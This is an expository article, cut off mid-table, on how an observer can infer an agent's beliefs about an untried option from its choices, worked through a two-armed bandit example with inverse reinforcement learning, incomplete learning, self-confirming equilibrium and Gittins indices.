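# Inferring an Agent's Beliefs About a Hidden Reward from Its Choices

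## What does the observer see, and what is hidden?

To infer beliefs from choices, an observer watches what an agent does and asks what it must have wanted and believed for those choices to make sense. Economists ask this about consumers and workers, psychologists study how people do it with one another, and machine-learning researchers ask it about people demonstrating a task for a robot to learn. Much of this work tries to infer what the agent wanted. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey the economic and machine-learning branches and describe both as attempts to recover preferences from choices made over time. The observer often assumes what the agent believes. Beliefs become the main question when the agent may know, be unsure of, or be wrong about the payoff of one of the options.

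### A known arm and a mystery arm

A small example comes from *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online book by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and colleagues. An agent chooses repeatedly between two levers, or "arms". The known arm always gives chocolate, which the agent values at c = 10. The mystery arm either always gives champagne, worth H = 20, or always gives nothing. In the book's version, the observer knows what the agent expects from the mystery arm and has to infer how much it likes chocolate. If the value of chocolate is instead common knowledge and the agent's expectation is unknown, the observer has to infer the agent's belief about the mystery arm.

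The agent takes chocolate ten times in a row and never touches the mystery arm. The observer wants to know why, and at least four explanations fit. The agent may know that the mystery arm is empty. It may be certain that the arm is empty and be wrong. It may be unsure, and think that a trial is not worth the chocolate it would have to give up. Or it may simply not care for champagne. Writing p for the agent's probability that the mystery arm holds champagne, the four look like this, with illustrative numbers:

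| Explanation | What the mystery arm gives | Agent's p | Value of champagne to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed agent | nothing | 0 | 20 |
| Mistaken agent | champagne | 0 | 20 |
| Unsure agent | either | 0.05 | 20 |
| Agent that does not like champagne | either | anything | 5 |

The informed agent and the mistaken agent have the same beliefs and the same tastes. They differ only in what is behind the lever.

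### Payoff, belief and value

The columns of the table are easy to confuse in ordinary speech. The prize an arm gives is a fact about the world, and the agent's belief about it is a probability. The value of the champagne depends on the agent's tastes, so two agents with the same p can value the same glass very differently. When the agent's tastes are not in doubt, one number can represent both the prize and its value, so H = 20 is usually enough. If the agent might dislike champagne, the observer has to treat the prize and its value separately.

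The well-known miners problem shows why an observer should separate the facts from the agent's beliefs about them. In the version given in *Modelling Rational Agents*, a philosophy course text, ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts and the water is rising. A rescuer has enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking the right one saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and if neither is blocked, one miner dies. A rescuer who thinks the shafts equally likely can expect five survivors from blocking either one and nine from leaving both open, so leaving both open is sensible. But to an onlooker who knows that the miners are in shaft A and assumes that the rescuer knows it too, the rescuer seems to have let a miner drown for no reason.

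Philosophers draw a related distinction between a person's actual preferences and their informed preferences, which are roughly what the person would prefer if they knew the relevant facts. The mistaken agent in the table has an actual preference for pulling the lever for chocolate but an informed preference for the other lever. *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* (Evans, 2015) discusses this distinction, then explains that inaccurate beliefs generally make preferences harder to infer because a person's choices depend on beliefs and plans as well as preferences.

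### How the agent decides

The two arms form a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the payoff of the one it picked. The agent starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to the possible payoffs before its first choice. Here the prior is the single number p.

The agent can compare the arms by their expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. If p = 0.3 and the agent chooses only once, the mystery arm has an expected utility of 0.3 × 20 = 6 and chocolate has 10, so chocolate is the better choice.

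An agent that chooses more than once can use what it learns from earlier choices, which changes the calculation. The number of choices it expects to make is its horizon, T. An agent that tries the mystery arm first will stay with it if it finds champagne and otherwise switch to chocolate for the remaining turns. With p = 0.3 and two choices, this plan is worth 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 10 = 19, just short of the 20 from two chocolates. With three choices the plan is worth 32, compared with 30 for chocolate alone, and with ten it is worth 123, compared with 100.

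So an agent can have good reason to pull a lever that looks worse on the next pull. An agent exploits when it takes the option that looks best now, and explores when it gives up some expected reward now to learn. Exploring is worthwhile when the untried option is promising enough and enough turns remain to use what the agent learns. The unsure agent in the table gives champagne only a 5% chance. Over ten choices, it expects 95.5 from trying the lever and 100 from staying put, so it declines, as would any agent in its position with p below 1/11.

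The agent updates its beliefs after each pull using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability that it would have produced what the agent saw, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. In the running example, the mystery arm always gives the same thing, so one pull is enough to learn what it gives. If a good arm instead gave champagne only half the time, an empty first pull would lower p from 0.3 to 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.18, and the agent would still be unsure. Pulling the known arm doesn't change p in either case, so an agent that keeps taking chocolate keeps the same belief about the mystery arm, even if that belief is inaccurate.

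The general framework for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the agent sees the state of the world, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with known probabilities. In a POMDP, the agent cannot see part of the state, so it uses clues to keep a running belief about that part and chooses actions based on that belief. MIT's lecture slides *Bandits* (2025) model a bandit as a POMDP whose hidden state is the payoff probability of every arm. In the running example, the hidden state is either "champagne" or "empty". The arm's contents may be hidden from the agent, and the agent's belief about them is also hidden from the observer.

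Real agents also slip. Observers commonly allow for this with softmax choice, in which the probability of an action rises with its expected utility but seldom reaches certainty:

$$P(a) \propto e^{\alpha \, EU(a)}$$

At α = 0 the agent picks at random, and as α grows it gets closer to always picking the best option. For the single choice above, 10 against 6, an agent with α = 0.2 takes chocolate 69% of the time and an agent with α = 1 takes it 98% of the time. Without allowing for some randomness, one odd choice would permanently rule out an explanation that otherwise fits well.

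The noise can be understood in more than one way. Rawat and Rust point out that economists derive the same formula by assuming that the agent never errs and that each option has a small, temporary attraction that the agent feels but the observer cannot see. On that reading, a stray pull of the mystery arm reflects a hidden, momentary taste rather than a mistake.

### What the observer may have to go on

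What the observer sees varies considerably between studies. In a classic statement of the problem, repeated in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind* (2023), the observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the agent senses "if needed", and a model of the environment "if available". Those two qualifications matter a great deal for questions about belief.

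If a careful agent takes chocolate when it has only one choice to make, the observer learns that p times the value of champagne is at most 10. The agent might be hopeful about the lever but lukewarm about champagne, or it might love champagne but expect nothing from the lever. Choices alone limit the combination of belief and taste, but the observer can't use them to separate the two.

An observer who also sees the outcomes can follow what the agent learns. Suppose the agent pulls the mystery arm once and then goes back to chocolate for good. An observer who saw that the pull gave nothing can explain the return to chocolate that way, but one who saw only the pulls must also consider that the agent got champagne and did not enjoy it. Seeing the outcomes doesn't help explain the run of ten chocolates, because the agent and the observer already knew what the known arm would give.

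An observer needs to know the true payoff to judge whether a belief is right or wrong. Without it, the observer might still conclude that p is close to zero, but couldn't tell whether the agent is informed or mistaken. An experimenter who set the arm's payoff knows it, but someone watching strangers choose restaurants often doesn't know how good the restaurants are.

Finally, knowing the agent's tastes lets an observer treat avoidance as evidence of belief. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who estimated what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chance of winning the game. They could do this because there was little doubt about what servers want (a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it) and because they restricted the form the beliefs could take. What people want is rarely this clear outside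 sport.

An observer with all of this information can rule out some explanations. Suppose the observer knows that the mystery arm holds champagne and that the agent values champagne at 20. The observer can rule out an informed agent, which would have pulled the arm, and an agent that does not like champagne. The agent must either be flatly wrong about what the arm holds or think champagne is too unlikely to be worth testing for in ten turns. If the arm is empty instead, the observer can rule out the mistaken agent but no longer the informed one.

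### The assumption of an informed agent

In most methods for learning from behaviour, the observer is uncertain about something else. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the unknown is the reward an agent pursues, which the observer infers from what the agent does. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP. They recognised that the answer is not unique, because many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, and proposed picking one that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives.

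*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still starts from an MDP with the reward removed. The observer has the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving between states and a record of an expert's behaviour, and looks for a reward under which the expert acted optimally. The paper notes that a reward of zero everywhere always qualifies. Under that reward all actions are equally good, so an agent that takes chocolate ten times might have no preference for it.

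An observer who assumes that an agent behaves optimally in an MDP also assumes that the agent knows its situation, because optimal behaviour is defined relative to the true state and the true probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), who turned IRL into a Bayesian calculation that yields a probability for each candidate reward, likewise took the workings of the environment as given and the demonstrator as an expert. Economists make a similar assumption, called rational expectations, that the agent's subjective probabilities match the real ones. Rawat and Rust call it "a strong identifying assumption". It is appealing because rewards and beliefs together have far more free parameters than the choice probabilities can determine, and an observer who can set the beliefs equal to the true probabilities has many fewer unknowns left. The assumption may also be roughly true in some cases, such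 as a taxi driver on familiar streets.

The inference goes wrong when the agent does not know what is behind the mystery lever. In this example the lever gives champagne, which the agent likes, but the agent is unsure of this, with p = 0.05, and takes chocolate ten times. An observer who assumes the agent is informed compares two hypotheses, that champagne is worth 20 to the agent or that it is worth 5, and allows for slips with α = 0.2. An agent that knew about the champagne would take chocolate 12% of the time if it valued champagne at 20, and 73% of the time if it valued it at 5. Each chocolate therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the lower value by about six, and ten of them multiply the odds by roughly 75 million. The observer becomes almost certain, wrongly, that the agent does not care for champagne.

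More data of the same kind only hardens the error. Nor does the softmax allowance rescue the observer, because it covers random slips and this agent is not slipping; it leaves the lever alone every time for the same reason. (Had the lever been empty, the informed-agent assumption would have done no such harm. An agent that knows the lever is empty takes chocolate whatever it thinks of champagne, and the odds between the two tastes stay where they started.)

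Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, argue that an observer who treats systematic departures from the best choice as random noise may conclude that an agent does not want an option it actually prefers but keeps failing to choose. This error matters in practice if a system learns people's tastes in order to choose for them. In the example, such a system would keep serving chocolate to someone who would have liked champagne twice as much.

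Inattention can mislead an observer in much the same way. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) notes that standard IRL treats all demonstrations as equally informative, even though a person showing a robot a task may overlook some of the features that matter to them. Its proposed method gives the first demonstrations little weight on the features the person seems to have neglected, then directs the person's attention to those features and asks for new demonstrations.

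Evans and colleagues drop the assumption that the agent is informed. Their model describes an agent by its utilities, its prior, its level of noise and its way of discounting the future, and the observer infers all of these together. They tested it on stories about people looking for a restaurant. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines how precisely an agent's whole model of the world, including how the things in it affect one another, can be inferred from behaviour. Inferring the agent's beliefs instead of assuming them removes the false certainty about champagne, but it also readmits every explanation that the informed-agent assumption had ruled out, and some of those predict exactly the same choices.

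## Why can knowledge and a mistaken belief produce the same choices?

The mystery arm's actual contents can affect an agent's choices only after the agent has pulled the arm. Until then, the informed agent and the mistaken agent make the same choices because they calculate them from the same p of 0 and the same tastes.

Allowing for slips makes no difference. With α = 0.2, each agent compares 10 for chocolate with 0 for the mystery arm and takes chocolate about 88% of the time. The probability of ten chocolates in a row is 28% for the informed agent and 28% for the mistaken one. A thousand in a row is wildly improbable, about 1 in 10⁵⁵, but it is equally improbable for both. For an observer who doesn't know what the arm holds, Bayes' rule then gives

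$$\frac{P(\text{informed}\mid\text{1,000 refusals})}{P(\text{mistaken}\mid\text{1,000 refusals})}=\frac{P(\text{informed})}{P(\text{mistaken})}\times\frac{0.88^{1000}}{0.88^{1000}}$$

and the last fraction is 1. An observer who began by thinking the agent three times as likely to be informed as mistaken still thinks so at the end. Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent when they give every possible observation the same probability, and over refusals these two are.

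The agents' choices match exactly because both agents are completely sure. If the mistaken agent instead gave champagne one chance in a thousand and looked only one pull ahead, it would choose the lever very slightly more often. A thousand refusals would then raise the odds that the observed agent is the informed one by a factor of about 1.6. But this shift reflects the difference in the agents' confidence, so it would be just as large if the less confident agent's lever were empty too.

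A cleverer method of inference can't get around this. Alpay and Alpay (2026) state the general result as Proposition 6.4 of *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*. Suppose two hypotheses imply the same distribution of data but call for different answers. Any method that uses only the data, even a randomized one, must give each answer with the same probability under both hypotheses. If it answers "informed" with probability q, it is right with probability q when the agent is informed and with probability at most 1 − q when the agent is mistaken. These probabilities can't both be above one half, so the method errs at least half the time under one of the hypotheses. The same argument applies however much data of this kind we collect.

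This bound applies to the worst case, and an observer can do better on average. If nine in ten agents who refuse such levers are informed, an observer who always answers "informed" will be right nine times in ten. That accuracy comes entirely from what the observer knew beforehand, and the observer will still be wrong about every mistaken agent.

### Why the error can last

Many false beliefs eventually meet contrary evidence. Someone who thinks a café closes at five may walk past at six and find it open. The mistaken agent doesn't get such evidence, because its belief keeps it from making the one pull that could provide it. An outsider could correct the belief by forcing a trial or disclosing the contents, but the agent itself sees no reason to choose differently.

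A greedy agent, which always pulls the arm with the best average so far, can get stuck like this, though perhaps only short-sighted agents do. Keskin and Zeevi (2017) explain in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control* that pulling one arm gives no information about the others, so in most settings a greedy agent has some chance of settling on a worse arm for good. Herbert Robbins noticed the problem in 1952 and proposed scheduling some experiments in advance, regardless of the averages.

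Even an agent that plans ahead and considers what a trial could teach it can get stuck on the worse option, as Rothschild (1974) showed in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*. The agent is a seller, and each price is an arm that produces a sale with some unknown probability. The seller updates by Bayes' rule, has an infinite horizon, discounts future profits and follows the best possible policy. Even so, there is a positive probability that the seller tries the better price only finitely many times and then charges the worse one forever. Rothschild called this incomplete learning.

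A small change to the running example produces the same result. Suppose a good mystery arm gives champagne three times in four, so it is worth 15 per pull on average, while a bad one always gives nothing. The agent starts at p = 0.3 and values a reward one turn later at 0.9 of the same reward now. Always choosing chocolate is then worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100, and always pulling a good arm is worth 150.

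- Trying the arm once gives champagne with probability 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.225. The agent then knows that the arm is good and stays, for a total of 20 + 0.9 × 150 = 155. Otherwise it goes back to chocolate, which is worth 0.9 × 100 = 90 from the next turn on. The plan is worth 104.6 overall, so the agent tries the arm.
- An empty pull lowers p to 0.075 / 0.775, or about 0.10. A second try would be worth only 94.7, so the agent quits.

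The first pull of a good arm is empty one time in four, so a quarter of the agents with a good arm abandon it after one pull and never return, without having made a mistake in reasoning. About one in ten of all the agents that quit has left a good arm behind. Each agent knows this chance but can't tell whether its own arm was good. Neither can an observer who arrives late and sees the agent choose only chocolate.

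Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, gave a simple proof that extends the result to many arms and general kinds of payoff. Banks and Sundaram had proved a similar result in 1992, but only for agents whose priors allow finitely many possibilities. Brezzi and Lai still assume that the agent discounts the future, that the arms do not change with use, and that beliefs about an arm change only when the agent chooses it.

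In problems of this kind, the best policy is to give each arm a score, called its Gittins index, and always pull the arm with the highest score. An arm's score is the guaranteed payoff per turn that would make the agent indifferent between trying the arm and taking that payoff. In the example, the mystery arm starts with a score of 11.5, above chocolate's 10, and one empty pull lowers it to 6.8. The agent then switches to chocolate, and because an arm's score can change only when the agent pulls it, the mystery arm's score stays at 6.8.

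Discounting is essential to these theorems. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (Jacko, 2019), a survey of the field, lists as a myth the claim that the Gittins rule leads to incomplete learning in general. In 1981 Frank Kelly proved that without discounting the rule leads to complete learning, which means it identifies the better arm with probability one over an infinite horizon. In the example, a more patient agent is less likely to abandon a good arm, though the chance never reaches zero while the agent discounts at all. An agent that values the next turn at 0.99 of this one quits only after three empty pulls, so it abandons a good arm one time in 64.

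An agent's beliefs may still be wrong after its behaviour has settled down. *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) shows that under general conditions a discounting agent's beliefs converge to a limit, which may or may not be the truth. Complete learning is optimal in some of the paper's cases but not in others. *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data* (Easley and Kiefer, 1989) shows that some policy only slightly worse than the best lets the agent learn everything its data could reveal, while other policies just as close to the best lead to very different results. So an observer who knows that an agent chooses optimally, or nearly so, still can't conclude that it has learned what the untried arm holds.

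Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018), in *Preference Discovery*, reach a similar conclusion about consumers who have to learn their own tastes. One of them had avoided celeriac for years because of a belief that it was nasty, then tried it and liked it. Their consumer learns everything about a good from one reasonable helping, much as the agent learns what the original mystery arm holds from one pull, but she has to give up whatever else the money would have bought. If she lives long enough, she eventually tries any affordable good that she expects to be better than her usual fallback, but she may never try one that she expects to be worse. Impatience, a short life, a low income and aversion to risk all make her less likely to try it. Her choices eventually become stable, partly because she stops trying new things. Economists sometimes read stable choices as a sign that people know what they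 like, but on this account that inference is unsafe.

### Early bad luck

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes a general bias called the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. A learner that repeats what went well and drops what went badly will keep testing an option it overrates, and the extra trials will bring its estimate down. If it underrates an option, it stops testing it, so the error persists.

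The learner doesn't have to drop the option completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) describes a case where a bad start only reduces the number of later trials. In terms of the two arms, suppose the mystery arm's payoff now varies from pull to pull and is on average exactly as good as chocolate. Each payoff is measured by how much better it is than chocolate, so the true average is 0, and the payoffs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The agent pulls the arm twice. If the average so far is positive, it pulls ten more times, and if negative, only once more. Then it takes the plain average of all the payoffs.

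If the first two pulls average +1, their total is 2. The next ten add nothing on average, so the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two pulls average −1 instead, only one more pull follows, and the expected final average is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but the later pulls dilute a good start much more. Over all possible starts, the mean final average is −0.141, and about 59% of agents end up rating the arm below chocolate, although the two are equally good. An agent that quits altogether after a bad start does worse, with an average error of −0.235 and a 68% chance of rating the arm too low.

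A Bayesian agent gives less weight to an estimate based on three pulls than to one based on twelve. Denrell shows that this removes the bias on average but not for most agents. In one of his simulations, the arms vary, with as many truly better than chocolate as worse, and the payoffs are noisy (a variance of 5, compared with 1 for the differences between arms). The agents know all this, yet 57.7% of them still end up thinking that their arm is worse than chocolate. The low estimates are numerous but moderate because they rest on few pulls, while the high ones rest on many pulls and can be more extreme, so the two balance in the average.

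An observer who finds that an agent underrates an option therefore has little reason to suspect prejudice or faulty reasoning, since correctly averaging a few unlucky trials is enough to produce the error. People may also start out pessimistic, since Guo reports in *Why so gloomy?* that subjects in bandit tasks begin with expectations that are too low. According to Denrell and March, the bias shrinks when learning is slower, less precise or less well remembered, because the learner then drops options less quickly. However, the learner also stays longer with options that really are bad.

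### Beliefs that the agent's own choices protect

The mistaken agent ends up in what game theorists call a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines this as a situation in which each player does what is best given their beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens along the path of play. Beliefs about what would happen after moves that nobody makes can be false. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' actual strategies. Self-confirming equilibrium is generally less demanding, since it requires only that players never see anything that contradicts their beliefs.

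With a single agent and two arms, the definition has two conditions. The agent's beliefs must agree with everything its own choices let it see, and those choices must be the best ones given its beliefs. The mistaken agent meets the first condition because it expects chocolate from the known arm and gets it. It meets the second because it believes the other arm is empty, which makes chocolate the best choice. The informed agent meets both for the same reasons. *Learning and Self-confirming Long-Run Biases* (Battigalli, Francetich and colleagues, 2017) studies such outcomes for a single sophisticated decision maker whose information depends on its own choices.

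In games with several players, false beliefs of this kind sometimes make no difference to what happens, but it is hard to say exactly when. Levine and Fudenberg gave conditions under which a self-confirming equilibrium must produce the same observed play as a Nash equilibrium. Seventeen years later, Kamada (2010), in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*, gave a counterexample to one of their theorems and proved a corrected version.

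Fudenberg and Levine's later paper, *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (2009), gives an example in which the data appear to support the false belief. An international agency has two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors. Occasionally one country refuses, and the investors take their money to the other. The agency's economists find in the data that a country without monopolies gets no investment and has a welfare of zero, while a country that grants them has an average welfare of 3.3. If both countries refused together, the investors would stay and each country would have a welfare of 4. This never happens, so nothing in the data contradicts the agency's belief, and the policy continues.

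Fudenberg and Levine explain that learning can settle on beliefs like these only under certain conditions. The agent has to learn from what it sees, and must not hold its prior so firmly that no evidence could change it. (An agent whose p is exactly 0 fails this condition, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero. A p of one in a million meets it.) The agent must also experiment too little to discover the truth. Impatient agents meet that condition easily, while patient ones have more reason to test the options they are neglecting.

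An overly optimistic belief, by contrast, can lead an agent to make the choice that proves it wrong. Fudenberg and Levine give the example of a ruler who taxes a peasant's harvest lightly in peacetime and heavily in wartime. An economist notices that heavy taxes bring in more revenue and recommends them in peacetime too. The peasant then sees no point in planting, revenue falls to zero, and the ruler learns that the advice was wrong.

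The same happens with the levers. An agent that wrongly expects champagne pulls the mystery lever, gets nothing, and goes back to chocolate having lost 10. An agent that wrongly expects nothing loses 10 on every turn and never finds out. The pessimistic error lasts longer, but it doesn't always do more damage overall. Fudenberg and Levine find that it does more damage when agents are impatient, but that the optimistic error can do more when they are patient. An observer can spot the optimist's error because the agent tries the mystery lever and then returns to chocolate. The pessimist only ever chooses chocolate, so the observer can't distinguish its choices from those of an agent that knows the lever is empty.

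## Which patterns of choice separate knowledge, doubt and error?

The value of a trial depends on how many turns remain, so an observer who knows that number can infer a limit on p from a single choice.

### When a trial is worth its cost

Suppose that T turns remain. If the lever is empty, trying it costs the agent one chocolate, worth c. If it gives champagne, the agent gains H − c on this turn and on every turn after it, or T(H − c) in all. A trial is worthwhile when p × T(H − c) is larger than (1 − p) × c, which rearranges to

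$$p > \frac{c}{c+T(H-c)}$$

The right-hand side is the trial threshold. With c = 10 and H = 20 it comes to 1/(T + 1), which gives the 1/11 found earlier for ten turns. The threshold also depends on how much better the prize is than chocolate:

| Turns left | Prize worth 11 | Prize worth 20 | Prize worth 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
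| 10 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

A refusal means that p is at or below the threshold, and a trial means that it is at or above. Refusals are therefore most informative when the threshold is low, which happens when many turns remain or the prize is large. An agent that passes up champagne with 100 turns left must be nearly certain that the lever is empty, whereas one that passes up a prize worth 11 with ten turns left may still give it an even chance. Trials are most informative when few turns remain or the prize is small. An agent that pulls the lever with 100 turns left may give champagne only a 1% chance, but one that pulls it on the last turn must give it at least an even chance.

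Clayton and Berry, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Bandits*, state the same condition as a break-even value, the payoff from the known arm at which the agent would be indifferent between the two arms. With T turns left and a prize worth 1, this value is Tp / ((T − 1)p + 1). For a prize worth 20 and ten turns left, an agent with p = 0.3 would refuse the trial only if chocolate were worth more than 16.2, while an agent with p = 0.05 would refuse it above 6.9.

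The formula also covers an agent that has no fixed horizon but discounts the future. If the next turn is worth γ times as much as this one, 1/(1 − γ) replaces T. *Computing Optimal Sequential Allocation Rules In Clinical Trials* (Katehakis and Derman, 1985) interprets 1 − γ as the probability that the whole experiment ends at any given time. With γ = 0.9, the experiment would last ten turns on average, and the threshold is again 1/11.

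If the agent plans well and never chooses by mistake, the observer learns no more from ten chocolates in a row than from the first. Choosing chocolate with ten turns left shows that p is at most 1/11. Choosing it again with nine left shows only that p is at most 1/10, which the observer already knew. This threshold rises as the turns run out, so each later choice of chocolate is easier to explain than the one before.

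Because agents sometimes slip, the later refusals provide some evidence, though usually not much. Suppose one agent has p = 0.05 and another has p = 0.3, and both make softmax choices between the two plans with α = 0.2. With ten turns left, the first agent refuses 71% of the time and the second 1%, so a refusal multiplies the odds in favour of the first by about 71. With three turns left, they refuse 83% and 40% of the time, so a refusal only about doubles the odds.

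All of this depends on the horizon that the agent has in mind, which may not be the one the observer has in mind. A traveller who passes a strange restaurant on the last night of a holiday and eats at the usual place has revealed very little about the strange one. If an observer takes the traveller for a resident with a hundred dinners to come, the same choice looks like near-certainty that the food is bad. (A greedy agent, which looks only one turn ahead, refuses at any p below 0.5 however many turns remain.)

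### What the first pull reveals

An agent that knew about the champagne from the start pulls the lever on all ten turns. An unsure agent that tries the lever and finds champagne does the same. The observer can tell an informed agent from an unsure one only if the lever is empty. The informed agent then never pulls it, while the unsure one pulls it once and goes back to chocolate.

An accidental pull can separate the informed agent from the mistaken one, which refusals cannot do. With α = 0.2, an agent that thinks the lever is empty has a 72% chance of pulling it by accident at least once in ten turns. If the agent was right, it gets nothing and goes back to chocolate. If it was wrong but its p was above zero (0.001, say), the champagne raises p to 1, and from then on it chooses the mystery arm 88% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can still tell a stray pull from a lasting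 switch to the mystery arm. A lasting switch rules out an agent that knew the lever was empty, but it doesn't distinguish the mistaken agent from an unsure one whose p was just under the threshold.

The observer also can't tell from one pull how confident an optimist was. An agent with p = 0.99 and an agent with p = 0.3 both try an empty lever once, get nothing, and leave. To measure confidence, the observer needs a lever whose failures the agent can attribute to bad luck.

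### An arm that pays at random

Suppose now that the mystery arm pays 1 on some fraction of pulls and 0 on the rest, and that the agent may not know the fraction, called the arm's rate. The known arm pays 0.3 on average. Since the rate could be anything from 0 to 1, a single number p can no longer describe what the agent believes. The usual choice is a Beta prior, written Beta(a, b), which gives each possible rate θ a weight proportional to

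$$\theta^{\,a-1}(1-\theta)^{\,b-1}$$

An agent with a Beta(a, b) prior expects the arm to give a reward with probability a / (a + b), as if it had already seen a wins and b losses. Each real win adds one to a, and each real loss adds one to b. Under Beta(1, 1), all reward rates are equally likely. Beta(4, 4) has the same average, 0.5, but real results move it more slowly because it is equivalent to eight imaginary pulls instead of two.

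After n straight losses, a greedy agent with a Beta(a, b) prior estimates the mystery arm's reward probability as a / (a + b + n), and it quits when this estimate falls below 0.3. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, the estimate is 1/3 after one loss and 1/4 after two, so the agent quits after two. With a Beta(4, 4) prior, the estimate is 4/13, or 0.31, after five losses and 4/14, or 0.29, after six, so the agent quits after six.

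| What the agent believes about the rate | Estimate at the start | Straight losses before it quits |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Beta(4, 4) | 0.5 | 6 |
| Beta(50, 50) | 0.5 | 67 |
| Knows that it is 0.5 | 0.5 | never quits |
| Beta(1, 4) | 0.2 | never starts |
| Knows that it is 0.2 | 0.2 | never starts |

Among agents that start from the same estimate, the number of losses before quitting measures the strength of the prior. The agent that knows the rate is 0.5 learns nothing from a losing run, so it would be right to continue after twenty losses. The last two agents in the table make the same choices, although one has only a weak hunch and the other knows the rate. The hunch puts the rate below 0.3, so a greedy agent never tests it.

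If the observer doesn't know the starting estimate, the losses measure something less useful. A greedy agent with s wins and f losses quits when

$$f > \tfrac{7}{3}(a+s)-b$$

Every win therefore lets the agent tolerate two and a third more losses, whatever its prior, and the prior matters only through the number (7/3)a − b. An agent with a Beta(7, 11) prior starts from an estimate of 0.39, while one with Beta(4, 4) starts from 0.5 and holds its estimate less firmly. Yet both quit after six straight losses and make the same choice after any other sequence of wins and losses, so the two priors are observationally equivalent for a greedy agent facing this known arm. This happens because Beta(7, 11) is Beta(4, 4) with ten more imaginary pulls, three of them wins, and pulls that average exactly 0.3 can't move an estimate across 0.3. A known arm paying 0.4 would separate the two priors at once,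 because only the Beta(4, 4) agent would try the mystery arm.

A confident optimist, by contrast, keeps pulling a bad arm despite poor results. Suppose the true rate is 0.1 and the agent's prior is Beta(50, 50). After five wins in 50 pulls, the agent's estimate is still 55/150, or about 0.37, so it keeps pulling. An informed agent would pull this arm only if its rate were at least 0.3, and an arm that good gives five or fewer wins in 50 pulls less than one time in a thousand. An observer who sees the results therefore has strong evidence that the agent is mistaken, but one who sees only the 50 pulls can't distinguish this agent from one that knows the arm is good.

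### How planning ahead lengthens a trial

An agent that looks further ahead will put up with more losses, because a win would benefit all the turns that follow. The Gittins index, the arm score introduced earlier, makes this exact. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, calculates it by comparing the uncertain arm with a safe arm that pays a fixed λ per turn. For a Beta prior, the advantage of having the uncertain arm available is

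$$V(a,b)=\max\Big\{\tfrac{a}{a+b}-\lambda+\gamma\Big[\tfrac{a}{a+b}V(a{+}1,b)+\tfrac{b}{a+b}V(a,b{+}1)\Big],\;0\Big\}$$

The first option in the braces is to pull. The agent expects a reward of a / (a + b), gives up λ, and moves to a new state with one more win or one more loss. The second option, 0, is to switch to the safe arm for good. The index is the smallest λ that makes V equal to 0. In practice, a computer starts with a trial value of λ, calculates V backwards from some distant turn, and then raises or lowers λ.

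The index can also be read as the price per round that a rational learner should be willing to pay for the right to play an arm and stop at any time (Lattimore, 2015, *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*). This price is the highest ratio of expected discounted wins to expected discounted pulls among all possible plans for stopping.

That makes it possible to check a value by hand. Suppose the agent starts from Beta(1, 1) with γ = 0.5 and plans to stop if either of the first two pulls loses, and otherwise to stay forever. The first pull always happens and wins with probability 1/2. The second happens with probability 1/2, counts for half as much, and wins with probability 2/3. The agent reaches the third pull with probability 1/3, and then expects to win 3/4 of the remaining pulls, which have a combined discounted weight of 0.5. The expected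 discounted wins are 0.5 + 0.167 + 0.125 = 0.792, and the expected discounted pulls are 1 + 0.25 + 0.167 = 1.417, so the ratio is 0.559. Katehakis and Derman's table gives 1.118 for this case as a total over all turns, which is 0.559 per turn after multiplying by 1 − γ. Plans that allow quitting later add too little to change the third decimal place.

Their tables and Villar's (2015) table for γ = 0.99 give the scores of a Beta(1, 1) agent during a losing run. With the known arm at 0.3, the agent quits when its score falls below 0.3.

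| γ | At the start | After 1 loss | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Quits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.200 | 0.167 | 2 losses |
| 0.5 | 0.559 | 0.376 | 0.280 | 0.222 | 0.184 | 2 losses |
| 0.75 | 0.621 | 0.426 | 0.318 | 0.252 | 0.207 | 3 losses |
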